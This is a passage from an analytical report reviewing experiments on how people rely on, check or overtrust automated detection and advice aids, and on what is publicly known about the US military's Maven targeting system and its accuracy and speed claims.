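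The aid also makes targets rarer in the images where people still have to search for them. Experiment 2 always had 48 images without a box, of which 20 contained a T with the 50 percent aid and only two with the 95 percent aid. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so rarity alone could make them less likely to find the last two. In the earlier example of ten launchers in 10,000 tiles, the detector leaves an average of half a launcher in about 9,800 unmarked tiles, or roughly one launcher per 20,000 tiles.

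People might have found many of the overlooked targets on another attempt. In Wolfe (2024), observers searched for Ts among Ls in images that each appeared twice. Someone who misses a quarter of the Ts each time should miss about 6 percent of them both times if misses are random, and much closer to 25 percent if some Ts are too hard to see. The errors were mostly random, even when the Ts and Ls were more alike. This is more encouraging than the evidence on skin lesions and aerial scenes, where different people struggled with the same images. However, the Ts were always in plain view, so the result may not apply to targets that may be hidden, such as a launcher under netting.

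*Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2020) summarises an earlier Sandia experiment in which unmarked targets did less harm. Participants found 74 percent of Ts without an aid and more than 90 percent when the aid marked them correctly. When the aid missed the T and marked nothing, they still found 75 percent. Their accuracy fell, to about 68 percent, only when the aid marked an L instead. So an unmarked image doesn't always make people search less carefully, and a mark in the wrong place can draw attention away from the target.

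False alarms can also be the more damaging error if each one takes time to check. Matzen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to keep up a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. An aid that raised many false alarms hurt their performance more than one that missed many events, because they had to stop and evaluate every alert. They also made more errors when the alerts were real. They relied less on the aid that missed many events and watched the raw data themselves. The letter task has no second task to interrupt, so it understates the harm false alarms would do to a busy analyst's work.

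### Warnings and expectations

All participants with an aid knew that it could be wrong, and in Experiments 4 and 5 Matzen and colleagues tried to get them to use that knowledge. In Experiment 4, one group read that correctly identifying the images without a T was the most important part of the task. This group found 51, 36 and 38 percent of the unmarked Ts with the 70, 80 and 90 percent aids, compared with 28, 20 and 30 percent for the group with standard instructions. The researchers think the instruction made people search the images without boxes more thoroughly, to confirm that they contained no T.

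An explicit warning that the aid might miss a T worked less well. The group that read it found 30, 31 and 32 percent of the unmarked Ts, no better than other groups in the same experiment. A general request to look out for the aid's errors worked somewhat better than the standard instructions for both kinds of error. Matzen and colleagues also cite work by Kunar and Watson on mammograms, in which warning people about the risks of relying on a computer's marks had little effect. Telling people not to use the marks improved their decisions when the marks were wrong, but leaves little reason to provide them.

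People's beliefs about an aid's accuracy may also affect how well they check it. At the end of Experiment 2, participants estimated how often the aid had been right. Among those with the 50 percent aid, people who overestimated it were right on 67 percent of the images where it was wrong, while people who estimated correctly were right on 85 percent. This doesn't show that their beliefs caused the errors, because participants had no feedback and anyone who missed the aid's mistakes would naturally conclude that it made few.

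Noticing some of an aid's mistakes may make people look harder for others, and an aid that mainly leaves things out gives its user few reasons to become suspicious. With the 90 percent aid in Experiment 3, participants rejected 89 percent of the false boxes when most of the errors were false boxes, and 50 percent when most were unmarked Ts. The first group also found a larger share of the unmarked Ts, 44 percent compared with 26 percent, but that difference could have been due to chance.

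### Cooling towers, novices and experts

The Sandia researchers ran a second task with photographs of real structures because many people cannot recognise a military vehicle or a nuclear facility, whereas anyone can tell a T from an L with a close look. Participants looked for hyperboloid cooling towers, the large curved towers found at many power stations, among smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. They searched either without an aid or with a simulated one that was right 80 percent of the time.

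The online workers, whom Gastelum and colleagues treat as novices, did better with correct boxes than with no aid, but worse than with no aid when it marked the wrong thing or missed a tower. Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2021) report in *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* that adding the aid lowered the workers' accuracy on photographs without a cooling tower. In the letter task, by contrast, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2021) found in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that false boxes reduced people's accuracy below the unaided level only when the aid was at its most accurate. Someone unsure what a cooling tower looks like can look closely inside a false box and still not know that it is wrong.

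Nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia did the same task. Correct outputs helped them, and wrong ones did not make them perform worse than they did without an aid, probably because they could judge a box's contents for themselves. It is less obvious why unmarked towers did them no harm, since experts also have to search an image that has no boxes. However, a cooling tower is large, and someone who knows its shape may see it at once.

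This is weak evidence that expertise protects people, because the researchers recruited only a few experts for what they call a case study, and so small a sample could miss even a fairly large harm. By contrast, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, found that wrong AI predictions tended to make experts perform worse in safety-critical work. Both results could be right, because the experts in the 2025 studies were not searching photographs for a familiar shape.

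The difficulty of the image may matter as much as the person's profession. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, report that novices relied on the aid more than experts did for the hardest cooling tower photographs. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) reports a similar effect of difficulty among online participants who judged faces with machine advice. Harder comparisons made them less accurate, easier to mislead with wrong advice and less aware of how accurate the advice was. An experienced analyst trying to identify an unfamiliar vehicle in a hazy image could rely on an aid much as the novices did.

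### Working radar analysts

One Sandia study tested working imagery analysts, though without an automated aid. In *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues compared eight professional radar imagery analysts, eight people, mostly engineers, who knew radar images well but did not search them for a living, and eight novices. Each participant saw 20 pairs of images. Each pair had a radar image of a scene and a second image showing what had changed there. Half the pairs contained the kind of target the analysts looked for at work.

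| | Analysts | Engineers and others | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar search, accuracy | 74.4% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Radar search, time per pair | 9.5 s | 14.5 s | 22.4 s |
| Time to first look at the target | 2.1 s | 3.0 s | 5.3 s |
| T among Ls, accuracy | 83.0% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| T among Ls, time per image | 3.5 s | 4.1 s | 4.7 s |

The novices did little better on the radar images than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The analysts were much faster than the other groups but were wrong on about a quarter of the pairs, and their lead in accuracy over the engineers could easily be due to chance. The analysts had at most 45 seconds per pair and no other sources, so they might well do better at work.

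On the letter task, the analysts were faster than the novices but no more accurate. This makes the online experiments somewhat more relevant to analysts, because the volunteers' unaided accuracy of about 80 percent is close to the professionals' 83 percent. Analysts might still react differently to a wrong box, because their experience might make them quicker to distrust it or their speed might leave them less time to notice the error.

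### Arrows, maps and graded highlighting

Besides boxes, researchers have studied attention cues in headsets that soldiers or pilots might wear, which overlay information on the user's view. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), participants searched for an object with cues in such a headset, and some of the cues were wrong. Cues that gave the object's location helped most, but the most effective cue was also the one people were most inclined to follow without checking.

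Cues for one kind of target can also make people overlook another kind. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999), in *Target Cueing in Visual Search*, had participants look for military targets in simulated terrain. Cueing helped them detect the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. A detector trained on tanks could have the same effect on an analyst, who might check all the tanks in an image and fail to notice an unfamiliar launcher beside them.

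Graded highlighting makes each part of the image more or less prominent according to its score, instead of drawing the same box around everything above a threshold. A launcher that scores 0.4 would get faint emphasis, whereas a box display with a threshold of 0.5 would leave it unmarked. This should help with unmarked targets, because the software no longer divides the image into places to check and places to ignore.

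Laboratory results for graded highlighting are promising. Kneusel and Mozer (2017), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search with Soft Highlighting*, found that it gave better results than boxes in both artificial and natural images. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) also found that people generally did better when a simulated aid showed the strength of its evidence at each location than when it gave yes-or-no marks, but their participants were not experts and their images were artificial. Graded highlighting cannot help with a target that the software scores no higher than the background, as may happen with good camouflage.

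The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* discusses an experiment by Kunar, Montana and Watson in which greater transparency about a detection aid made people's decisions in visual search worse. How information is presented can also affect decisions. In an experiment described in *When Does Seeing Become Believing?* (Matzen, 2022), more people chose to flee an imaginary wildfire when they saw the probability as a grid of icons than when they saw the same probability in numbers. A detector's score of 0.5 might similarly seem more alarming as a bright patch on a map than as a number in a list.

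The University of Waterloo's *Exploring Human-Artificial Intelligence Integration in Safety-Critical Domains* describes ongoing research on how to display AI confidence to people whose work is closer to that of imagery analysts. The participants are radiologists, and members of the Royal Canadian Navy and allied navies who look for mines in sonar images. The researchers plan to show them how well each image is represented in the AI's training data, which could warn them of domain shift. They expect this to improve decisions, but the experiment on transparency is a reason to wait for the results before assuming it will.

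### How close the experiments are to analysts' work

The Sandia volunteers had little reason to try hard, since they earned two dollars however well they did and a missed T had no consequences. Of the first 58 people to do the task without an aid, 21 did so badly that the researchers excluded them. Professional analysts are presumably more careful, and care makes a large difference. With the 70 percent aid and the same set of images, master workers found 66 percent of the unmarked Ts, while ordinary workers found 28 percent. But the task took only about ten minutes, with 120 images at about five seconds each, and even a careful analyst may tire over a whole shift.

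The simulated errors were probably easier to catch than a real detector's. The researchers deliberately made the Ts that the aid missed no harder to see than the ones it marked. A real detector tends to miss targets that people also find difficult, and its false alarms tend to look like the target. Checking a false box would also take longer than in the experiments, because an analyst might need several minutes and another image to decide whether it contains a launcher or a fuel lorry.

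The biggest difference between the letter experiments and the launcher example is how common the targets are. In Experiment 2, 60 percent of images contained a T, so most boxes were correct for every aid except the 50 percent one, whose boxes were correct about 44 percent of the time. In the launcher example, about 200 of the 210 marks are false. Analysts would see false marks all day, which could keep them alert or lead them to dismiss marks without looking, including the few correct ones. For each launcher the detector missed, they would also have thousands of unmarked tiles to search. The letter experiments suggest that analysts would find few of the missed launchers, but can't be used to estimate how few when targets are so rare.

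The estimates are also least precise for the best aids, which would interest an agency most, because each participant in Experiment 2 saw only four unmarked Ts with the 90 percent aid and only two with the 95 percent aid. Matzen and colleagues recommend longer tasks, rewards for accuracy and participants experienced in the work. The letters and the cooling towers gave different results, so *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* adds that developers should test an aid in the setting where people will use it, especially if the target is hard to define. For geospatial intelligence, that would mean giving working analysts a real detector's output on satellite images in which targets are rare, and public experiments that combine all of these conditions are hard to find.

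## Survey experiments on accepting or rejecting machine advice

In survey experiments on machine advice, each participant judges a single object without having to search for it, receives advice from a machine or another person, and may then change the answer. Some of these studies are much larger than the laboratory ones, and several recruited soldiers or cadets, but their tasks are less like an imagery analyst's work.

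### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Two of the studies use the same task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave it to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave it to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a guide to three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. In five practice rounds, they had no time limit and learned each time whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed, with a time limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. The last five were harder because one feature could be completely hidden, leaving no way to work out the answer.

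After giving a first answer, participants read a message with the opinion of a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants then saw a reminder of their first answer and gave a final one. In a ninth, control condition, the team could not be reached and the first answer was final.

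### What a changed answer measures

Kahn and colleagues sort the outcomes into four kinds:

| | Advice correct | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant changes the answer to match | Correct use | Automation bias |
| Participant does not | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

This works only when the advice contradicts the first answer. If someone correctly identifies an aircraft as friendly and the algorithm gives the same answer, keeping that answer does not mean rejecting the advice.

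The aircraft studies also can't show how often people would change their minds without advice, because the control condition gave them no chance to change their answers. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes a better design, in which the same people categorised the same images once without advice and once with it. The researchers could check whether correct advice improved each person's answers and wrong advice made them worse.

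Another difficulty is that the advice was right only about half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers. Anyone who could beat chance unaided should have ignored it. Rejecting it could not count as algorithm aversion under the strict definition, which requires the advice to be more reliable than the participant's own judgement. But participants did not know how accurate the advice was, so the experiments measure how people treat advice when they know little about its quality. Analysts may be in the same position when they receive a new detector.

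### Nine thousand adults

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding concerns people's background in AI. They expected people with none to distrust AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to fall in between. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They combined measures of familiarity (such as having read about AI in the news), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming, and use of applications that contain AI) into an index of AI background.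 The table shows how likely people were to change their answer after advice from the algorithm, with other factors held constant.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the differences are small. On the combined index, people with a middling background changed their answers 5 percentage points more often than people with none.

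The fall at the highest levels of AI knowledge is less certain than the rise, because very few people knew that much. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16 percent figure for the combined index also appears to be for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. The highest score was 0.86, and the published equation gives about 19 percent for that score, almost the same as for people with no background.

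A high rate of switching also doesn't necessarily mean over-reliance, since some switches correct a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn found that among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose with AI background, from about half to nearly 70 percent. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at telling good advice from bad, although they may have been more careful or better educated. The survey measured people's knowledge of AI but did not change it, so it can't show that teaching them would have the same effect.

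Other influences on switching were also modest. After advice from the algorithm, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the message described the algorithm as well tested. That description made a substantial difference only to people who already trusted AI more than average. People's skill mattered more. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got every practice round right.

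### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues surveyed West Point cadets in May 2025 to find out whether future officers behave differently. They compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They tested three hypotheses:

1. Cadets show more automation bias than the public, because officers expect to fight at a speed that encourages them to delegate to machines and may not understand AI's technical limits.
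2. Cadets show less automation bias, because West Point teaches them about AI and they expect to use such systems in combat.
3. Cadets show less algorithm aversion, because the military trains them to use decision aids.

The measured rates come from the easier rounds, in which participants had enough information to check the advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
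| Average AI background, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Automation bias, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Automation bias, share of those with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion", share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, which supports the second hypothesis. The adjusted figures account for differences in age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. The estimate for cadets is imprecise because it is based on only 20 cases of automation bias. The true adjusted rate could plausibly be from 4 to 12 percent.

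Kahn and colleagues found no support for the third hypothesis, since the two groups had almost the same rate of "aversion". However, that rate probably doesn't measure aversion. The cadets' rate is based on 516 rounds, which is about how many easier rounds they played with AI advice, including rounds where the advice agreed with them. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of these, and the researchers counted 229 as aversion. Since cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, most of the 229 were probably rounds where the cadet already had the right answer and the algorithm agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

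The same problem affects automation bias, but there it probably makes the cadets' advantage look smaller than it is. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The cadets were right more often in practice, so they probably had more opportunities to be misled, yet they followed wrong advice less often.

### Were the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated than the public's, meaning that it matched the AI's reliability more closely. Part of their evidence is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the message described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it described the adviser as still in testing. The public's rates were nearly identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate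 than the other one. An agency would have to make sure that such descriptions were true.

The cadets were also reluctant to change their answers whoever gave the advice. They switched in 6.5 percent of rounds with the algorithm and 6.1 percent with the human analyst, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cadets may therefore have been more confident in their own answers, or more stubborn, rather than wiser about AI. The paper's summary table gives higher switching rates for both groups, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, without explaining the discrepancy.

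Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the gap either. When Kahn and colleagues controlled for group, AI background had no significant effect on how often people followed wrong advice. In the earlier survey's equation, switching peaks at a background score of about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index. If that curve applied to them, they would have been among the most inclined to follow the algorithm.

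Self-selection could explain some of the difference between the cadets and the public. The course director invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. Those who took part may be unusually conscientious. If the other 293 had followed wrong advice as often as the public did, the rate for all 529 would have been about 14 percent, much closer to the public's 18 percent but still below it.

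Effort may matter more. Members of the public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, although they had no time limit. Many may have misunderstood the task or not been trying, and people who click at random will often change an answer for no reason. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the practice score, but a score from five rounds is a crude measure of attention.

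The two groups also answered three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. By then, many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022. Surveying young civilians in 2025 would have separated the effect of the date from that of being a cadet.

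Neither group faced consequences for wrong answers. This can't explain the gap by itself, but cadets may have taken the task more seriously because it resembles their future work. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports face-matching experiments, suggests that people may agree with an AI more readily when mistakes have no consequences, because they have little reason to check it. On the other hand, an officer who has to decide in seconds might check less than a cadet at a desk. The survey is therefore better evidence that the groups differed than of how often officers would follow wrong advice in a war.

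Cadets are not always hard to influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then asked them how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in a hypothetical war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49 percent of those with the robot and 48 percent of those with the human changed their answer. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The question had no correct answer, so the study doesn't measure automation bias. It does suggest that the aircraft task may have made cadets look more resistant to advice than they are on questions they can't settle by looking.

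### Strikes and shooting decisions

A larger military study found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) says participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

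The result suggests that people become more cautious about machines when a mistake could kill someone. But preferring human intelligence is algorithm aversion only if the machine is at least as reliable, and comparing approval rates does not establish that. An explanation that makes people trust a system more is also helpful only if the system is right. Shereshevsky urges caution because the findings come from a single study with clear limitations.

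A smaller set of experiments in Australia, reported in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, found no significant effect of AI labels on trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. The trainees watched videos of a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. Some videos carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. The labels made no significant difference to 54 trainees, and the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need them. They darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees, but the labels still had no significant effect.

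The trainees ignored the labels even though they were often making the wrong decisions. In one set of clear videos, they shot people holding a camera about 70 percent of the time, based on the study's statistical model. They may have fired before looking properly at either the object or the label. The samples were also small, especially the second, so the labels could have had a moderate effect that the study did not detect.

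### Drone strikes and random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report the highest rates of deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 adults online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two thirds of a second each. A symbol on each picture marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

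Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could process such images but might make mistakes. It did not actually process the images, and it disagreed with each participant in half of the 12 trials, whether or not the participant's answer was correct.

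| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct, all trials | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Following random advice can leave people doing worse than chance. If someone is right 65 percent of the time, a robot that contradicts them at random is wrong in 65 percent of the disagreements. Always giving way would reduce their accuracy in those trials to 35 percent. The online participants gave way about two thirds of the time and ended up at 41 percent. (This is slightly lower than the reversals alone would produce, so their first answers in those trials may have been less accurate than usual.)

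The loss over the whole task would be about half as large, because the robot agreed with people in the other half of the trials, where they almost always kept their answers. Overall accuracy would fall from 72 to about 63 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to about 53 percent online.

The robot affected people's confidence even when it didn't change their answers. Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information. A poor detector could similarly reassure an analyst if it happened to mark the shape they had already picked out. Participants who rejected the robot's advice became 8 to 9 points less confident.

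Holbrook and colleagues interpret the reversals as overtrust, which is correct given the robot's actual accuracy. However, deferring was defensible given what participants knew. Those who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs, and the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The frequent disagreement was a clue that something was wrong, because the robot contradicted participants in six of the 12 trials, while a perfect robot would have contradicted a typical laboratory participant in only three or four. But participants could not easily have recognised this clue, since they never found out how often they were right.

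Giving the robot a human shape made little difference. Online participants reversed their answers in 68 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65 percent with a machine that showed its answer in a text box. Most analysts' software looks more like the text box, so the use of humanoid robots is not a strong reason to dismiss the result. The memory task is a better reason, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it bears no resemblance to real military identification.

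Holbrook and colleagues' reversal rates of 58 and 67 percent look much higher than the rates in the aircraft studies, partly because they count only disagreements. In the nine-country survey, the advice would have contradicted people in about half the rounds, and people changed their answers in 23 percent of all rounds. Even if every change followed a contradiction, people would have given way in about 46 percent of disagreements, which is still below both of Holbrook and colleagues' rates.

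The remaining gap may reflect how easily people could check the advice. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared, so participants could check the robot's advice only against an uncertain memory. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the visible features with the guide. An analyst's situation is more like those aircraft rounds when the image of a tank is sharp, and more like the drone task when it is only a few blurred pixels.

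### One object or a whole scene

In all these experiments, participants answered questions about something already in front of them. The experiments therefore cover an analyst's work in classifying an object or deciding what to do about it, but not in finding it. Participants could follow wrong advice, but they couldn't overlook a target that the machine had failed to mark. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not measure such errors of omission. In the Sandia search experiments, people with an aid did worst on targets the aid had failed to mark.

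Checking advice about three features of one aircraft is also much less work than rechecking a whole image for launchers that a detector may have missed. Someone who is good at rejecting wrong advice could therefore still miss most of the launchers the detector missed.

The experiments also differ in when the advice appeared. In the aircraft and drone tasks, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas in the search experiments the boxes were on the screen from the start and could influence where people looked. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they decide for themselves first. Participants in the aircraft studies might therefore have followed more wrong advice if it had appeared along with the aircraft.

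The number of false reports also depends on how rare the target is. The advice in the aircraft studies was right about half the time, whereas in the example of ten launchers in 10,000 tiles, about 200 of the detector's 210 marks are false. If an analyst accepted false marks at the cadets' adjusted rate of 8.3 percent, the final report would contain about 17 launchers that do not exist, or about 36 at the public's rate of 18.2 percent. An analyst who knew that most marks were false would probably accept fewer than either figure suggests. The survey rates do not measure how many launchers the same analyst would find in the 9,800 unmarked tiles.

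## What is known of Maven in operational use

Maven shows a real detector's marks to people who may act on them in a war, which no experiment can do. But the US military publishes little about the results. Outsiders rely on officials' speeches, a few researchers who have watched the system in use, and *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The book draws on hundreds of interviews, according to a review by Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*.

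### From sensor to commander

NGA Maven supplies detections from satellite images and drone video. The agency's director at the time said that by May 2025 it was getting millions of detections a day (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). Users saw them through more than 35 military software tools.

The data company Palantir built the best known of these tools, the Maven Smart System. It is a shared digital map that combines detections with other information, such as drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into it in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

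CSIS and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describe roughly this path from image to strike:

1. A satellite or drone records an image, and a computer vision model marks possible targets in it.
2. The Maven Smart System highlights the image for an analyst and draws a yellow box round each mark.
3. The analyst accepts or rejects the label, and can check it against other sources on the same map.
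4. Targeting staff narrow the accepted objects down to lawful targets and rank them.
5. The software suggests weapons for each target, comparing them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. The chain of command approves or refuses the strike.
7. Analysts study new images to judge the damage.

In *Transforming Terrain*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview from late 2024, Whitworth said that computer vision is most useful at the start of this process, for discovering targets. He called Maven an aid to decisions and "not a decision-maker".

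An analyst who accepts or rejects a label does much the same job as the volunteers who checked boxes in the Sandia experiments. A target that the model misses may go unchecked, especially if the software chooses which images analysts review.

CSIS says the software makes reviewing labels "quick and straightforward". One officer described the work to Manson as rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This sounds like automation bias, but a competent analyst might also work this way when nearly every marked object is obviously a tank.

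### Users and status in late 2026

Officials say the number of users has grown very quickly. The 2026 figures come from James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

| Date | Users | Official |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Under 5,000 (implied) | Whitworth |
| January 2025 | Under 10,000 (implied) | Whitworth |
| May 2025 | 20,000 | Whitworth |
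| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Mazol |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Mazol |

The two officials may have counted different things. Whitworth gave the number of active users of NGA Maven across all its tools, while Mazol seems to have counted people with access to the Maven Smart System.

Many of the newer users probably never look at an image. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps widened its access to Maven on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

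Both artillery units and intelligence agencies work with detections. The Kentucky National Guard says its 138th Field Artillery Brigade, deployed under Central Command, used the Maven Smart System with an NGA service called Broad Area Search – Targeting to find and identify enemy equipment. NGA analysts got wider access to Maven in 2025 through a $28 million contract with Palantir (MeriTalk, 2025).

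In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record (a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget) by the end of September. His memo also put the software entirely under the Chief Digital and AI Office, which had shared responsibility for Maven with NGA. NGA's analysts were still using Maven's computer vision in April, according to Bredenkamp's testimony.

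The Chief Digital and AI Office is now called the Super Intelligence Office because President Trump ordered agencies in September to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". In November, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, and the office's website listed only its two most senior officials (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

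### Claims about speed and workload

Whitworth told a panel that computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40 percent more sensor imagery in the past year than before, according to Defense Daily. The article doesn't explain how this was measured. The analysts may have looked at 40 percent more images themselves, or the software may have scanned more images and shown them only the ones it marked. In either case, the figure doesn't measure how many more targets they found.

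The claim that Maven cuts the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes comes from Whitworth's 2025 speech, in which he described one unit's targeting cell in one exercise. He did not name the unit, give the times or say how many of the targets it had identified correctly.

He also reported that the delay in running NGA's models had fallen by 80 percent in a year, and said the best measure of a year's progress was "how quickly you're running inference". Speed matters a great deal when a launcher may drive away within minutes, but a faster model also produces its false positives sooner.

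Probasco claimed in 2024 that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Whitworth said in 2025 that the corps had matched and even exceeded the older cell, and CSIS quoted Probasco's version in 2026. All three accounts probably rest on the same finding.

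Probasco's team interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and attended one development exercise in June 2023. Their paper describes how the army and its suppliers developed the software, but gives no target counts, times or error rates for either cell. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, since the corps worked through simulations and fired at practice targets, whereas the cell in 2003 faced an enemy who could move and hide.

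Much of the saving in staff may come from software that gathers and moves data, rather than from image analysis. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If that were literally true, software that gathered the data instantly would let the same staff do 33 times as much analysis, even without computer vision. Stanley similarly said that targeting had involved eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

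Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The analysts who checked for methane leaks needed more than ten minutes, on average, to reject a false alarm.

### How accurate the detections are

The few public accuracy figures for Maven are old and hard to interpret. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the first algorithm, deployed in December 2017 to analyse drone video, could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy after a week. But in Kraus's account of the early deployments, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and even after it had begun to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong.

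Both accounts could be right if they refer to different measures. A detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles but also wrongly marks 100 rocks and sheds as vehicles has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 44 percent. Such a detector could still be useful. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

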